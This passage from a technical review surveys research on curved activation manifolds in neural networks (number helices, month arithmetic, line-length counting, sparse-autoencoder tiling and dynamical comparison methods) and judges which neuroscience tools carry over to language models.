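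The evidence for separate states is strong for weekdays, but weekdays are already a discrete concept. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. They also caution that low sensitivity to small changes may not reliably identify the states a model normally visits.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from a formula instead of an SAE. They took GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which showed strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

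a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The curve is a generalised helix, with an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of up to nine. Its weights come from linear regression after PCA has reduced the activations to 100 dimensions. The period of 100 was chosen partly because people write numbers in base ten.

To test it, they gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed and replaced the activation on that number with the one the helix predicts for the original number. The table shows how much this raised the model's score (logit) for the original answer in the best layer, compared with other replacements.

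| Task | True activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix did better than PCA and much better than a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. The evidence is weaker for the three tasks where PCA did better, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model may use additional structure in those tasks.

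Counting holes would not have revealed the helix, because the linear term keeps the curve open and gives it the same Betti numbers as a straight line. Without that term, all four periodic components would return to their starting values after 100, and the curve would close into a loop.

### A circle that the calculation bypasses

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating the helices for a and b to produce the helix for a + b, much as one turns the hand of a clock. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning the circle of months.

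They located this step in layer 18, at the last token of the question. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14 or, oddly, 114 to an unrelated sum. The activations at that point contained circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but circular probes did not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

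Most of the calculation in that layer depended on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 percent.

This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the activation on the day or month named in the question. The model evidently reads that day or month from the circle, but an intervention that changes the answer doesn't show that the later calculation has the same geometry.

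### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) explains in unusual detail how a model uses a curved manifold. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of individual letters, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains.

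The team started with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten features each responded to a range of character counts, with wider ranges at higher counts, much as place cells respond to parts of a track. The team then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six axes captured 95 percent of their variance. A linear regression also predicted the count well (R² = 0.985), so an analyst who relied on it alone might have concluded that the counts lay along a straight line.

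Removing the leading axes of this curve from one early layer harmed the model's predictions substantially only when the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, the team took a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, subtracted the average activation for 42, and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part.

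The curvature helps the model compare the count with the line width. Each attention head scores earlier tokens, and the scores determine which tokens it draws information from. Some heads rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The score is then high when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A linear map could not match numbers on a straight line this way, because it can only stretch or shift them. The bends also keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without very large activations for high counts.

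Making each count similar only to its neighbours would ideally take many dimensions, as with De and Chaudhuri's narrow tuning curves. Compressing the curve into a few dimensions produces ripples, so counts some distance apart become slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in the activations and reproduced it in a simple simulation.

This is the strongest of the language-model examples, because Gurnee and colleagues found the shape, showed that the model depends on it and explained what the bends are for. But the curve consists of averages over many tokens, and probes that estimated the count from a single token had a typical error of five characters. The method also required knowing which variable to average over, and they say it takes a lot of researchers' time.

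*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tried using an idealised helix as a training target. A model fine-tuned towards this helix misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for one fine-tuned on the task itself. The idealised shape evidently leaves out something the task requires.

### How sparse autoencoders break up a manifold

Ten features for 150 counts is a compact description, but an SAE can divide a manifold much more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. A circle fits in two dimensions, but the SAEs kept reducing their training loss by using dozens of directions, each active on a short arc. The penalty on active directions favors this tiling because fewer directions are then active at each point.

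Tiling could prevent an SAE from finding rarer concepts. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a manifold falls as n^(−β) when the SAE uses n directions for it. If β is smaller than α, dividing a common manifold more finely eventually reduces the loss more than learning another rare feature. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features because a single manifold took up so many of the directions.

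Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. In their experiments, when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the manifold and the loss soon levelled off. The cones that Engels and colleagues found have this kind of variation, which is some reason to think the worst case is uncommon.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature. Ideally, a small, fixed group of an SAE's directions would span each concept's manifold, but none of the five types achieved this on average. The share of variance explained kept rising well after the number of directions exceeded the manifold's linear dimension. The SAEs spread each manifold over many overlapping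 features, some of which responded to several separate parts of it. For example, many features for the concept of years responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years.

The information is therefore still there, but an analyst has to work out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which gives each pair of features a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active and for their links to other features. A negative coupling can also indicate a shared manifold, since features that cover different arcs of a circle rarely fire together. The couplings separated the features for colours, days and temperature well, whereas cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not.

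That comparison was small, using only three features for each of three concepts. The same procedure also found a group of features related to uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text, which nobody had specified in advance. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping unreliable and see it as a workaround until someone designs autoencoders to find curved objects directly.

### Quadratic features

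Bilinear autoencoders are one attempt at such a design. Each feature multiplies two weighted sums of the activations, so it is a quadratic function, and combinations of features can describe curved surfaces. For instance, x² + y² has the same value everywhere on a circle centered at the origin. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained these autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They grouped features that interacted strongly and used only the weights to choose three axes for displaying each group.

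They inspected about 50 groups and say they illustrated the most interesting ones. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half the groups showed some additional nonlinear structure. One example was an off-centre circle for the first digits of years.

Each plot included only the 64,000 of 256,000 inputs that activated the group most strongly, and this kind of selection can create a ring. The meaningful order of the digits suggests that selection does not explain everything, but surrogate data would provide a proper check. Dooms and Gauderis leave interventions for future work, so we don't yet know whether the model uses any of these shapes.

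### Comparing the dynamics of recurrent networks

Recurrent networks apply the same rule at every time step, so they suit methods that compare flows. In *Interpretable statistical representations of neural population dynamics and geometry*, Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2023) tested MARBLE on small recurrent networks. Each network had to report whether a stimulus was present in both of two periods separated by a delay. After training, the team weakened the stimulus in 20 steps and simulated 200 trials at each strength.

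MARBLE's distances divided the 20 stimulus strengths into two groups. The boundary matched the point where the network's fixed points changed and the network stopped performing the task correctly. The team then compared networks that had learned different solutions. In one, separate groups of units responded to the two kinds of stimulus, and in the other, the units responded to both. MARBLE and canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching linear combinations of activity, both distinguished the solutions, but only MARBLE detected the gradual change with stimulus strength.

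This is good evidence that local flows contain information that linear alignment misses. It does not test whether MARBLE can handle a curved manifold in a trained network, because the activity in these networks lay on a plane.

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares whole flows instead of local ones. As *DFORM* (2024) explains, DSA first approximates each network's dynamics with a linear system, usually in more dimensions than the original, then looks for the change of coordinates that makes the two systems' flows as similar as possible. For example, the states of two networks might both move around a circle, one by 10 degrees per step and the other by 30. Their point clouds have the same shape, but no rotation or reflection of the axes makes their dynamics equal, so DSA reports a difference.

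Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) aims to detect whether two systems are topologically conjugate, meaning that a continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns one system's paths into the other's. Conjugate systems share certain characteristic rates and frequencies, which DSA estimates using a linear approximation. Systems that are not conjugate can share them too, so a small DSA distance is evidence of a common mechanism but not proof. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) applies the method to networks during training, and *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a faster version.

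### Grid-like units in trained networks

Recurrent networks also let researchers study the grid-cell torus in a system where every connection is known. In 2018, Banino and colleagues trained a network to track its position from its own movements, a task called path integration, and found units with hexagonal firing patterns. Some researchers took such results as evidence that grid cells are a natural solution to path integration. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained many networks and found that most learned the task without grid-like units, which appeared only with particular training targets and settings. Sorscher and colleagues replied that theory predicts which of these choices should produce grid-like units.

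A torus in a trained network's activity is evidence about how the network represents position, but it does not show that the network has rediscovered the rat's grid cells, because a torus does not require hexagonal patterns. Units whose activity varies in parallel bands across the floor encode one angle, and bands in two directions give the two angles of a torus. Schøyen and colleagues (2023) studied a trained network in which the units that formed a torus had patterns more like bands than grids. Removing those units damaged path integration, while removing the most grid-like units did not.

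### Which tools transfer

| Tool | Record on artificial networks |
|---|---|
| PCA or regression on a known variable | Useful, with interventions to support the shapes it found |
| Sparse autoencoders | Useful for finding candidates, but they split manifolds into pieces |
| Bilinear autoencoders | Promising pictures, no interventions yet |
| MARBLE and DSA | Useful for comparing small recurrent networks |
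| Persistent homology | Mostly weak gains over simpler measures |
| LFADS | Used on simulated spikes from trained networks, mainly to test LFADS itself |
| CEBRA, pi-VAE, MIND and SPUD | Apparently untried on language models |

CEBRA's published uses appear to be confined to biological recordings, as in *BrainWideBench*, though nothing in the method rules out other data. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022), the preprint that introduced it, notes that CEBRA applies more widely because it does not model how the data arise. An analyst could use activations in place of spikes, with months or character counts as labels. As with headings, however, circular labels could produce a ring by themselves. An intervention would also require turning a point in the embedding back into an activation, which CEBRA's encoder cannot do. Regression does this directly.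 pi-VAE has a decoder that does it, but the analyst would have to replace its Poisson model of spike counts with one that allows negative and fractional values.

CEBRA's time mode and MIND need an ordering in which neighbouring states are related. Token order works for a quantity like the character count, which rises gradually along a line of text. It works poorly for weekdays, since the word after "Monday" is rarely another day. Layer order is an alternative, but a model with 32 layers gives only 32 steps per token.

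LFADS has a more basic mismatch with language models. It assumes that a single rule governs how activity changes from one step to the next, but each layer of a typical language model has its own weights. Within a layer, a token's activation also depends on many earlier tokens, not just the previous one. A recurrent network does follow a single rule, but an analyst with access to the network's weights already has that rule.

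SPUD may be the easiest to try. It needs no labels or ordering, but one ring must dominate the cloud of activations, so the analyst would first have to isolate a single concept. A group of SAE features could do this without labels. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses labelled examples to learn the subspace for one concept, assuming that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the text. Gupta and colleagues isolated weekdays by placing all seven after the same opening words and subtracting the average of the seven activations. This reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. A spline fitted to the result would still cross the gaps between days, so the analyst would need to check whether any real inputs produce activations there.
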